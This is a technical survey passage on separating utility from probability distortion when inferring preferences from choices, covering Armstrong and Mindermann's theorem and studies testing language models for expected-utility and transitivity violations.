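Suppose one agent has the utility function u(x) = x and the weighting function w(p) = p². It values a gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at p²x. Since its utility equals money, p²x is also its certainty equivalent. A second agent has u(x) = √x and does not distort probabilities. The gamble's expected utility is p√x, and the sure amount with that utility is (p√x)² = p²x. The two agents therefore have the same certainty equivalent for every gamble with one prize. Both would exchange a 50%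 chance of 100 for any sure amount above 25. However many such choices we observe, we cannot tell from them whether an agent's caution comes from how it weights probabilities or how it values money.

More generally, when an agent values one-prize gambles at w(p)u(x), raising w and u to the same power changes none of its choices. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and money a utility of x^0.88, but a weight of 0.37 and a utility equal to money would predict the same choices between such gambles. All four options in the common ratio example have one prize. If an agent reliably reverses its preference there, w cannot be a power of p. This rules out undistorted expected utility but barely constrains the curvature of u.

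Gambles with two prizes can separate the explanations. In a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 36, the first agent gives the 100 a weight of 0.25 and the 36 the remaining 0.75, so its certainty equivalent is 52. The second agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so its certainty equivalent is 64. If both agents can choose between this gamble and a sure 58, the first takes the 58 and the second takes the gamble.

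In 1996 the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe turned this idea into a method for measuring u without knowing w. The experimenter first asks the agent for the prize x₁ that makes an even chance of x₁ or nothing as good as an even chance of 36 or 16. The experimenter then asks for the x₂ that makes an even chance of x₂ or nothing as good as an even chance of x₁ or 16. Both increases in the larger prize compensate for the same loss, from 16 to nothing, and the weights stay the same, so u(x₁) − u(36) = u(x₂) − u(x₁), whatever weight the agent gives to an even chance. The first agent answers 84 and 132, in equal steps of 48, so its utility is proportional to money. The second answers 100 and 196, and the growing steps show that its utility function is concave.

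The method assumes that an outcome's weight depends only on its probability and rank. If weights may also depend on the size of the prizes, u(x) = x can fit the second agent after all. The weight on the prize of 100 must then be 0.44 when the other prize is 36 and 0.25 when the other prize is 0. This alternative is not far-fetched, since Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people's weights vary with the outcomes.

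Closeness to expected utility does not identify the underlying utility function either. Chambers and Echenique state their approximate axiom by matching each lottery to an equally good gamble between the best and worst prizes, then using that gamble's chance of the best prize. If prizes run from 0 to 100, the first agent finds a sure 25 as good as a 50% chance of 100. Treating those chances as utilities makes 25 worth half as much as 100, which gives a square-root utility function, although the agent's own is linear. An expected utility function can therefore fit an agent's choices closely because its utilities include the distortion.

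### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how much a machine can learn about what people want by watching what they do, with no assumption about the form of the distortion. They describe an agent by its policy, which specifies the action it takes in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. For lottery questions, the state is the question and the action is the answer. The reward function corresponds to u, and the planner includes both the distortion and the way the agent compares options.

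A planner maps a reward function to a policy, and the pair is compatible with the policy it produces. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Observing more of an agent's choices therefore cannot identify its reward function, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

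Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that produces the agent's policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another treats the agent as perfectly rational, combining a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

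Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true reward function and have the true planner reverse the signs back before planning, the policy is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. For example, an agent that likes money and picks the option with the highest expected utility makes the same choices as one that hates money and picks the option with the lowest.

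Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. All their results on simplicity assume a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, because one could contrive a language that gives any chosen pair a very short name. The argument about reversed signs does not need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot select the right reward function.

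A structural explanation can be short without showing which part of its formula is utility and which is distortion. One utility function and one weighting function are far shorter than a list of a model's answers, which is a good reason to expect the formula to predict new answers of the same kind. But the formula is short because the choices are regular, and a degenerate pair can contain the same formula, with a reward of 1 for whichever option the formula selects.

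The division between utility function and distortion matters when someone acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about unreliable reward signals to an assistant that knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### What can narrow the possibilities

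People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions, that they did not learn from observation alone. The most common one in machine learning is that an agent chooses the best action subject to random error, as in the softmax rule. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modeled specific biases, including short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the preferences.

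Prospect theory uses the same strategy. It assumes that the agent prefers more money to less, chooses the option it values most, and distorts probabilities only through w. These assumptions exclude the planner that ignores rewards and the agent that hates money, so the theorem no longer applies, but the resulting utility function is only as credible as the assumptions.

Even for people, the assumptions are contested in cases like the Allais paradox. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to it were rational, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. We can assume that a person wants more money because we know what people do with it. This is harder to assume of a language model, which will not spend the prizes in a lottery question.

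Richer choice data help only when an assumption of this kind is in place, as with the gambles on 100 or 36. If an agent is known to choose optimally, observing it in enough different environments reveals its reward function up to a change of scale. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails when the agent's rationality is unknown.

Evidence other than choices can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her call fits either explanation. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell them apart by reading the code.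 Under the first explanation, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half. Under the second, it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half.

Reading a system's code can distinguish the utility function from the distortion only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Researchers who look inside a language model for separate representations of utility and probability must also establish what each one represents, and they have no labels to guide them.

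### How noise imitates distortion

Random error can also produce what looks like a distortion, as in the earlier case of an expected utility maximiser that took the sure 3,000 in 80% of runs. If the utility gap is smaller, at 1 unit of logistic error in the first question and 0.25 in the second, the usual common ratio pattern appears in about 32% of paired runs and the reverse in about 15%. With 100 pairs, a split of 32 to 15 would normally be statistically significant, and a researcher who explained it with a curved w would wrongly attribute a distortion to the agent.

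The economist Graham Loomes made this point in 2005, and Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and co-workers developed it in 2024. They proposed asking for valuations instead of choices. The agent states the sure amount it values as much as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser without errors gives the same answer to both questions, while an agent with the usual common ratio effect gives a larger answer to the second. In new experiments they found no systematic effect in the aggregate, but individuals varied widely, and those who showed the effect in their valuations also tended to show it in their choices.

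*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* disputes both parts of the case. Paired choices are biased when errors are added to expected utility, but not when the utility function itself varies at random. The paper favours the varying utility function, partly because an agent with additive errors will sometimes choose a lottery that is clearly worse than the alternative. That argument is weaker for a language model, which can make obvious mistakes and whose softmax step does add error to the scores.

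Errors can also bias average valuations. Suppose an agent has u(x) = √x, and its judgement of a lottery's expected utility is equally likely to be 3 units too high or 3 too low. Without errors, it would answer 2,560 to both questions. With them, its answers average 2,569 to the first and 2,704 to the second. The same error is four times as large relative to the second question's utilities, and converting utility back into money inflates the average more when errors are larger. The agent therefore appears to show a common ratio effect, although it has no distortion. The paper proves that, with suitable errors of this kind and a suitable power utility function, an expected utility maximiser could produce any pair of positive average valuations. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this bias, but any proportion can arise if the errors in the two answers are correlated.

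The paper recommends looking for a majority that reverses between the two questions, since additive errors alone cannot produce one. In 79% of 143 experiments on people, a larger share chose the safer option in the first question than in the second. The majority reversed in the usual direction in 41% of the experiments and in the opposite direction in 7%. The effect therefore still appears under this stricter test, but in only about half as many experiments.

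In the experiments by McGranaghan and co-workers, the majority reversed in each direction 10% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the choice of amounts and probabilities. The paper simulated an agent with a moderate probability distortion on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Its preference reversed in only 10.5% of them, all with a sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value. A model may therefore have a substantial distortion even if arbitrarily chosen lotteries produce few reversals. But a high rate of reversals on carefully chosen lotteries does not measure how often the distortion affects choices in general.

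A reversed majority is also inconclusive when the choices come from a mixture of utility functions. Suppose a language model uses one expected utility function in 60% of runs and another in 40%, with logistic errors in both cases. The first function favours the sure 3,000 by 3 units of error, and the second favours the 80% chance of 4,000 by 20 units. The model then takes the sure 3,000 in 57% of runs, but takes the 25% chance of 3,000 over the 20% chance of 4,000 in 41%. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks both gaps to a quarter, so errors often reverse the weaker preference but rarely the stronger one. Additive errors and a fixed mixture of expected utility orderings can together reverse the majority, although neither could do so alone.

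A test that allows for every possible combination of noise and mixture can miss real violations of expected utility. The same paper considers a criterion that rejects expected utility only if no mixture of noisy expected utility maximisers could have produced the choice shares, provided each maximiser picks its intended option at least half the time. In 10,000 simulated data sets from an agent with prospect theory preferences, this criterion rejected expected utility 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times. To separate distortion from noise, a researcher therefore has to limit in advance how the noise can behave. The researcher could check those limits against the data by repeating each question many times and varying the size of the utility gaps.

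### Whether the formula could have fitted anything

In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) measure how flexibly a formula can fit different patterns of choice. They generate artificial rules that assign a certainty equivalent to every two-prize gamble. The only conditions are that the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes and never falls when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. They fit the formula to a sample of error-free answers from each rule and test it on other gambles. The formula's restrictiveness is its average squared error divided by the error from predicting the expected value. A score of 0 means the formula can reproduce any such rule, and a score of 1 means it does no better than expected value.

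They also measure completeness, which is the formula's improvement over expected value in predicting real answers, as a share of the improvement that a flexible machine-learning model achieves. The data were 4,459 certainty equivalents that 179 people gave for 25 lotteries.

Their version of prospect theory has the utility function u(x) = x^α and the weighting function

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

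where γ sets the curve of the weights and δ raises or lowers them all. With samples of 100 answers, the full formula has a restrictiveness of 0.123, so it removes 88% of the expected value rule's error on artificial rules that have nothing to do with prospect theory. Fixing δ at 1 raises the score to 0.584, and the formula predicts the real answers almost as well. The third parameter adds a great deal of freedom and almost no accuracy on these data.

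Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a formula with γ alone predicted people's answers better than one with α and δ, and was more restrictive. They also tested how well language models could forecast the human valuations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote prediction programs in two ways, once without running any code and once as an agent that could run and compare programs. The two procedures were almost equally accurate on the human data, with completeness scores of 0.988 and 0.989, but the agent could have fitted a much wider range of data. Its restrictiveness was 0.025, compared with 0.328 for the procedure that ran no code. On the artificial rules, the agent often used formulas outside rank-dependent utility, including some whose probability weights depended on the prizes.

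The scores depend on how the researchers generate the artificial rules, although full prospect theory and the two Claude procedures ranked in the same order under two alternative methods. The same test would be useful for formulas fitted to language models' choices, such as the one with five adjustable numbers that Tak and colleagues use. A good fit from a restrictive formula is much better evidence of regularity in the choices than a good fit from a flexible one, but it doesn't show how much of that regularity comes from utility and how much from distortion. For gambles with one prize, u(x) = x with w(p) = p² makes exactly the same predictions as u(x) = √x with undistorted probabilities, so the two have the same restrictiveness and the same completeness.

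### What a fit can recover when probabilities are not stated

Lottery questions state the probabilities, but many practical decisions do not, so the agent's beliefs are unknown as well as its utilities and the size of its errors. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, asks which of these a researcher can recover. In Helzner's model, the agent chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(αV), where V is the option's subjective expected utility, calculated with the agent's own degrees of belief, and α is the agent's sensitivity. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the previous formula.) At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. Doubling all the utilities and halving α would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so Helzner fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

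Helzner simulated choices from agents with known parameters and tried to recover the parameters from the choices. The sensitivity estimates showed little overall bias, and the 90% interval contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, although precision was worse for highly sensitive agents. Beliefs and utilities, however, could be recovered only weakly and jointly. Choices depend on their product through expected utility, so a stronger belief in a good outcome can offset a lower utility for it. Many combinations of beliefs and utilities therefore imply nearly the same choices.

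Adding lotteries with stated probabilities should help separate utilities from beliefs, since beliefs play no part in them. Helzner proves that sufficiently varied lotteries determine the utilities, given unlimited data. But with a realistic number of choices, replacing some of the original questions with lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. A proof that choices can identify a utility function in principle may therefore be of little use in an experiment of ordinary size. Standard calibration checks do not reveal the problem, because each parameter can pass separately even when the data barely distinguish beliefs from utilities.

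Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using tasks about insurance claims and bets on urns with partly unknown contents. Each model answered at several sampling temperatures. Sensitivity showed a clear pattern of variation with temperature in two of the four model-task combinations, and the other two were inconclusive. The results support comparisons within one experimental design, but not a ranking of the two models by rationality.

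Sensitivity measures how closely choices follow expected utility, and the model has no term for a distortion, so a regular distortion can show up as noise. Suppose an agent makes no random errors, always takes the sure 3,000, and always takes the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000. If each question is asked once, the best-fitting expected utility maximiser with logistic errors would take the sure 3,000 in 85% of runs and the 25% chance of 3,000 in 61%. The agent would therefore look erratic, even though its choices are consistent. Repeating the questions would expose the mistake, because the agent would never take the 25% chance of 3,000.

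## Axiom tests: how often language models fail, and whether the failures are random

Researchers can test a language model for violations by asking it the questions that expose them in people and counting the answers that no utility function fits. The counts vary widely between models and questions, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many violations random error alone would produce.

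### Allais questions and other classic problems

In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reported that text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, violated the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, but in the opposite direction to people. The model became more risk-averse where people become less so.

Rank-dependent utility can produce this opposite reversal, but only with an unusual weighting function. In Allais's original lotteries, an agent that reverses this way turns down a sure 1 million for the lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. It then takes an 11% chance of 1 million over a 10% chance of 5 million. With u(0) = 0 and amounts in millions, these choices require

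w(0.10)[u(5) − u(1)] > [1 − w(0.99)]u(1) and

[w(0.11) − w(0.10)]u(1) > w(0.10)[u(5) − u(1)].

Together they imply that w(0.11) − w(0.10) is larger than 1 − w(0.99), which means the step from 10% to 11% has more weight than the step from 99% to certainty. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for people, the first step has only about a tenth of the weight of the second, so if a distortion produced GPT-3.5's answers, it was different from the one estimated for people.

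In later tests, models answered more like people. In a Research Square preprint, Puutio and Do audited GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek using 1,600 completions. On Allais-type lotteries, the models violated independence 36% of the time on average. The failure rates were 34% for consistency over time, 33% for framing and 32% for strategic reasoning in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Puutio and Do call the pattern strikingly human-like and attribute it to training on next-token prediction.

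Noise alone can produce a violation rate of 36%, so that rate does not establish a human-like bias. Noise can also produce an apparent common ratio effect. If a violation is an inconsistent pair of answers, a model that answered at random would violate the axiom in 50% of pairs. An expected utility maximiser that chose its preferred option in 76% of runs of each question would do so in about 36% of pairs. Its violations would go in the human direction and the opposite direction equally often, so the split between the two directions is more informative about bias than the total rate.

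In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, including the pair in which people take a sure gain of 500 but gamble to avoid a sure loss of 500. The other ten concerned beliefs and tested for errors such as the gambler's fallacy and the neglect of base rates. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

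On questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models gave less human-like answers and were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. The models that reasoned best about probability also had the most human-like preferences, so poor handling of probabilities is unlikely to explain those preferences.

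Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pulls the answers towards human preferences, but they did not test this. Familiarity could also contribute, because the questions come from famous experiments and a larger model is more likely to have learned the usual answers. Telling the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility made the answers modestly more rational.

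These figures do not measure how often models violate expected utility theory. The preference questions cover more than risk, and on the pair about gains and losses, only choosing the sure amount both times counted as rational. A model that gambled both times was classed as "neither", although a utility function that curves upwards would produce those choices. The question about probability weighting is especially relevant to structural explanations. All four of the large, recent models gave some answers to it that were neither rational nor human-like, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro it was the only question where this happened. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and several of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested seem mostly to calculate expected values.

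### The expected utility property

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to a large set of choices and checked whether it extended to lotteries, rather than looking for contradictions in a few questions. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, usually ten times per prompt. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they started with a random selection, then added pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

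The fitted model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). It predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x in 84% of runs. The fitting procedure adjusts all the averages and spreads to match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

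To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues used the model's choices to fit a utility to each lottery, as if it were another outcome. They compared this fitted utility with the lottery's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. Suppose that receiving $100 has a utility of 0.8 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1.2. A lottery with a 50% chance of each has an expected utility of −0.2. If the utility fitted to the lottery is −0.4, the gap is 0.2.

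The average size of this gap fell as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same trend appeared for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not state, with a correlation of −0.68 between MMLU score and gap size. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates. But for these events, a gap may come from the model's preferences or from a wrong assumption about its beliefs.

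A related test used twenty scenarios, each with two starting situations that lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to those implied by the probabilities and the utilities of the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering the chance of a promotion. The models' values therefore seem to reflect how the world usually works, which is encouraging but different from following whatever probabilities a lottery states.

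The shrinking average gap is good evidence that larger models come closer to expected utility on these lotteries, but weak evidence about whether the remaining gaps are systematic or random, because averaging absolute gaps discards their direction. If a model had Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, it would always value an even chance of two outcomes below its expected utility, by 8% of the difference between the outcomes. Random errors of the same size would give the same average. The result is also easier to reconcile with Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models give more human-like answers, because the average gap over many lotteries can shrink while a few well-known questions still produce reversals.

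Another limitation is that the spacing of the fitted utilities comes from how often the model chooses each outcome, not from choices between lotteries. Suppose a model values gambles at their expected money, but distinguishes 4 from 8 only as reliably as 50 from 100. Its fitted utilities will be close to the logarithm of money. An even chance of 100 or 4 is worth 52, and the logarithm of 52 is 3.95, but the average of the logarithms of 100 and 4 is 3.00. The test finds a large gap, although the model has violated no axiom. A perfect score on every lottery would show that the fitted averages satisfy expected utility, but a poor score may only reflect the pattern of the model's errors.

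### Objections about option order and framing

Many of the weaker preferences in these data depend on which option comes first. GPT-4o often picks "A" whichever outcome has that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picks "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, rather than as a sign that it has no preference to measure. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

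The example shows that GPT-4o's answers respond to the amounts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. A constant pull towards "A" can hide a weaker preference between the outcomes. Suppose that being the preferred outcome adds 1 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, and being labelled "A" adds 4. The model then chooses the preferred outcome in 99% of runs when it is "A" and in 5% when it is "B". The average is 52%, whereas without the pull it would be 73%. In common ratio questions, dividing the probabilities also shrinks the gap in expected utility, so the pull can hide the preference more easily.

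To test for framing effects, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels and varied the wording. They also placed the questions after long software engineering tasks. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions were highly correlated. This is evidence that the ranking of outcomes is stable, but highly correlated utilities can still assign very different values to gambles. If one version of the question gave u(x) = x for amounts between 0 and 100 and another gave √x, the correlation would be 0.98. Yet an even chance of 100 or nothing would be worth 50 for certain under the first and 25 under the second.

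The prompt is also ambiguous, and these variations do not fix that. It asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model might read this as asking which of two pieces of news is more welcome, without assuming that choosing one prevents the other. Choosing $500 over a stranger's recovery would then not mean giving up the recovery for the money. One variation replaces "prefer" with "select", but this leaves both readings open. A better test would state in each option what happens to the other outcome.

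### Tests of transitivity, including gambles

Transitivity is easier to test than independence because it applies to any set of options. Chen and co-workers, cited in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), tested how GPT-3.5 divides a budget between goods as prices change. Its choices largely, but not perfectly, satisfied the axioms that make such choices consistent with a utility function. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended this kind of test to nearly 40 models, using moral dilemmas without risk. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would give. However, their list mixes disasters with small gifts, and any rough ranking would order most of those pairs the same way.

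The most direct evidence about lotteries comes from *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). The study used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, including a set by Tversky that runs from a 7/24 chance of 5.00 to an 11/24 chance of 4.00. Neighbouring gambles have similar probabilities, so an agent that ignores small differences could choose in a cycle. Song and colleagues presented every pair to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in both orders, in six number formats and with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 choices, each made in a single token without reasoning.

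Because the answers vary from run to run, transitivity has to become a condition on frequencies. Let P(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B. Song and colleagues tested two conditions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) is at least 1/2. The majority choices then form no cycle.
- The mixture condition: P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is at most 1. This must hold if the model draws each answer from a fixed mixture of transitive rankings, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

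For every combination of model, gamble set and format, they calculated a Bayes factor for each condition, which measures how much better the condition predicts the data than an account with no restriction. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were failures of the mixture condition and one was a failure of weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, although all six formats described the same gambles.

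All the failures came from chat or instruct models, which are further trained to answer users, and none from base models, which only continue text. This counts against Puutio and Do's suggestion that next-token prediction makes models irrational. But the base models may have passed because they ignored the gambles. A model that always answers "Gamble 1" chooses each gamble in half of the pooled runs. With Song and colleagues' twenty answers per pair, its Bayes factor would be about 19 in favour of the mixture condition and exactly 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. The base models' results did consistently favour the mixture condition. The test therefore shows that cycles between gambles were rare in these models, but not that stable preferences were the reason.

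### Whether one noisy ranking is enough

A model can avoid cycles and still choose in ways that simple random error does not explain. The usual test is strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that one ranking with independent errors of equal spread has to obey. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, it requires that

P(A, C) ≥ max( P(A, B), P(B, C) ).

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 80%. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose A over C in at least 80% of runs, because A and C are the furthest apart in preference. A frequency of 60% would violate this condition but satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

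Chawla and colleagues applied this test to their seven open-weight models on all four tasks (jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives). They measured the deficit, the average amount by which P(A, C) falls short. Finite samples produce some deficit even when one ranking generates every answer, so they built a null model to estimate how much. They ranked the 50 items in each task by their average share of wins and fitted the chance that one item beats another as a rising function of the difference in their averages. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and calculated the deficit in each.

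The real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. The excess persisted within each of eight combinations of role-play, wording and option order. The median excess across these combinations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

They then fitted a mixture of rankings to the choices. Ranking k applies with probability πₖ and gives item i a score θᵢₖ. The probability of choosing i over j is

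P(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ],

where αₖ is the chance that the model simply tosses a coin. The fit allows up to five rankings and summarises how many it uses with an effective number. This equals 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two have equal weight. The moral dilemmas also provide a useful comparison with people. The human answers came from many individuals who disagree, and the method found 2.6 rankings in them. Among the language models, the number on that task ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

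### How well the mixture explains the failures

The number of rankings is uncertain in several cases. Four of the 28 fits to language models did not converge properly, so the sampling algorithm had not settled on a reliable estimate. All four produced estimates of more than one ranking. In simulations with known answers, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. The highest estimates, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas and for OLMo 3 on city populations, are close to the limit of five, so those fits may be using every available ranking to account for some other irregularity.

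Models can also produce several rankings when only one is correct. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's fitted rankings put it third, and the most common one puts it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Finding several rankings is therefore not in itself evidence of several sets of values, since uncertain knowledge can produce them too. In a lottery question, different ways of doing the arithmetic might have the same effect.

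For nine of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fit produced one ranking or very nearly one. A single ranking of this form satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with the coin tosses included, so the fitted model leaves any excess deficit in these cases unexplained.

| Model and task | Effective number of rankings | Excess deficit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
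| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, half-lives | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, jokes | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, jokes | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, city populations | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 1.11 | 0.02 |

Of the nine combinations, only Qwen 3.6 on city populations has a negligible excess. The excess averages 2.9 points across all nine, compared with 4.3 points across the 18 others for which Chawla and colleagues report it. OLMo 3 on half-lives has one of the largest excesses, even though the fit gives it a single ranking. A mixture of rankings may explain part of the excess elsewhere, but something else must cause it in these nine cases, and that could also contribute in the others.

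Option labels are a plausible cause of these failures. Chawla and colleagues label the items in each question with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair of items and reuses them in every run. A model that tends to pick some letters over others would therefore have a fixed bias in each pair, and neither adding runs nor reading the model's logits instead of sampling answers would remove it. Such biases can break strong stochastic transitivity even when the model has only one ranking of the items, and a few extra rankings could not capture them. The paper's controls cover wording and order but not letters. Drawing new letters for every run would be a simple way to test how much they matter.

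The null model is also narrower than Chawla and colleagues claim. They say it covers every random utility model, including the one in "Utility Engineering". But Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own spread, and unequal spreads can break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives A over B in 63% of runs, B over C in 92% and A over C in 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so the result is 18 points short, even with a single ranking and independent errors. This could happen if A were a joke that a model sometimes rates highly and sometimes fails to understand.

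Unequal spreads cannot produce a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average still wins most comparisons. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom a runaway car should hit. The model usually chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. If that pattern is stable, no single ranking with independent errors explains it. A mixture of rankings could, but under the mixture condition that Song and colleagues used, the three majorities in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds. Three majorities of 80%, for example, would rule out any mixture in fixed proportions.

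The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts held-out answers. Chawla and colleagues held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time, and the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It was small or absent on jokes and city populations, although the fitted mixtures contained several rankings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with other accounts that can produce cycles, such as items that differ on several dimensions or errors that are correlated between items. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate correlated errors from a mixture.

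Several rankings therefore describe some of these choices well, especially on moral dilemmas, but the evidence does not show that they are the general cause of the failures.

### What transitivity failures imply for choice under risk

The low failure rate in the Llama experiments is compatible with a strong distortion of probabilities, because rank-dependent utility violates independence but never produces cyclic preferences. The low rate is evidence against cruder rules, such as ignoring small differences in probability, because the gambles were designed to expose such rules.

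Reliable cycles in preferences between lotteries would damage the usual structural explanations more than violations of independence do, because they would rule out rank-dependent utility, whatever its utility and weighting functions. Regret or a rule that ignores small differences could still explain them. Cycles between jokes or cities would not rule out rank-dependent utility, because a model might compare jokes inconsistently and still treat stated prizes and probabilities systematically.

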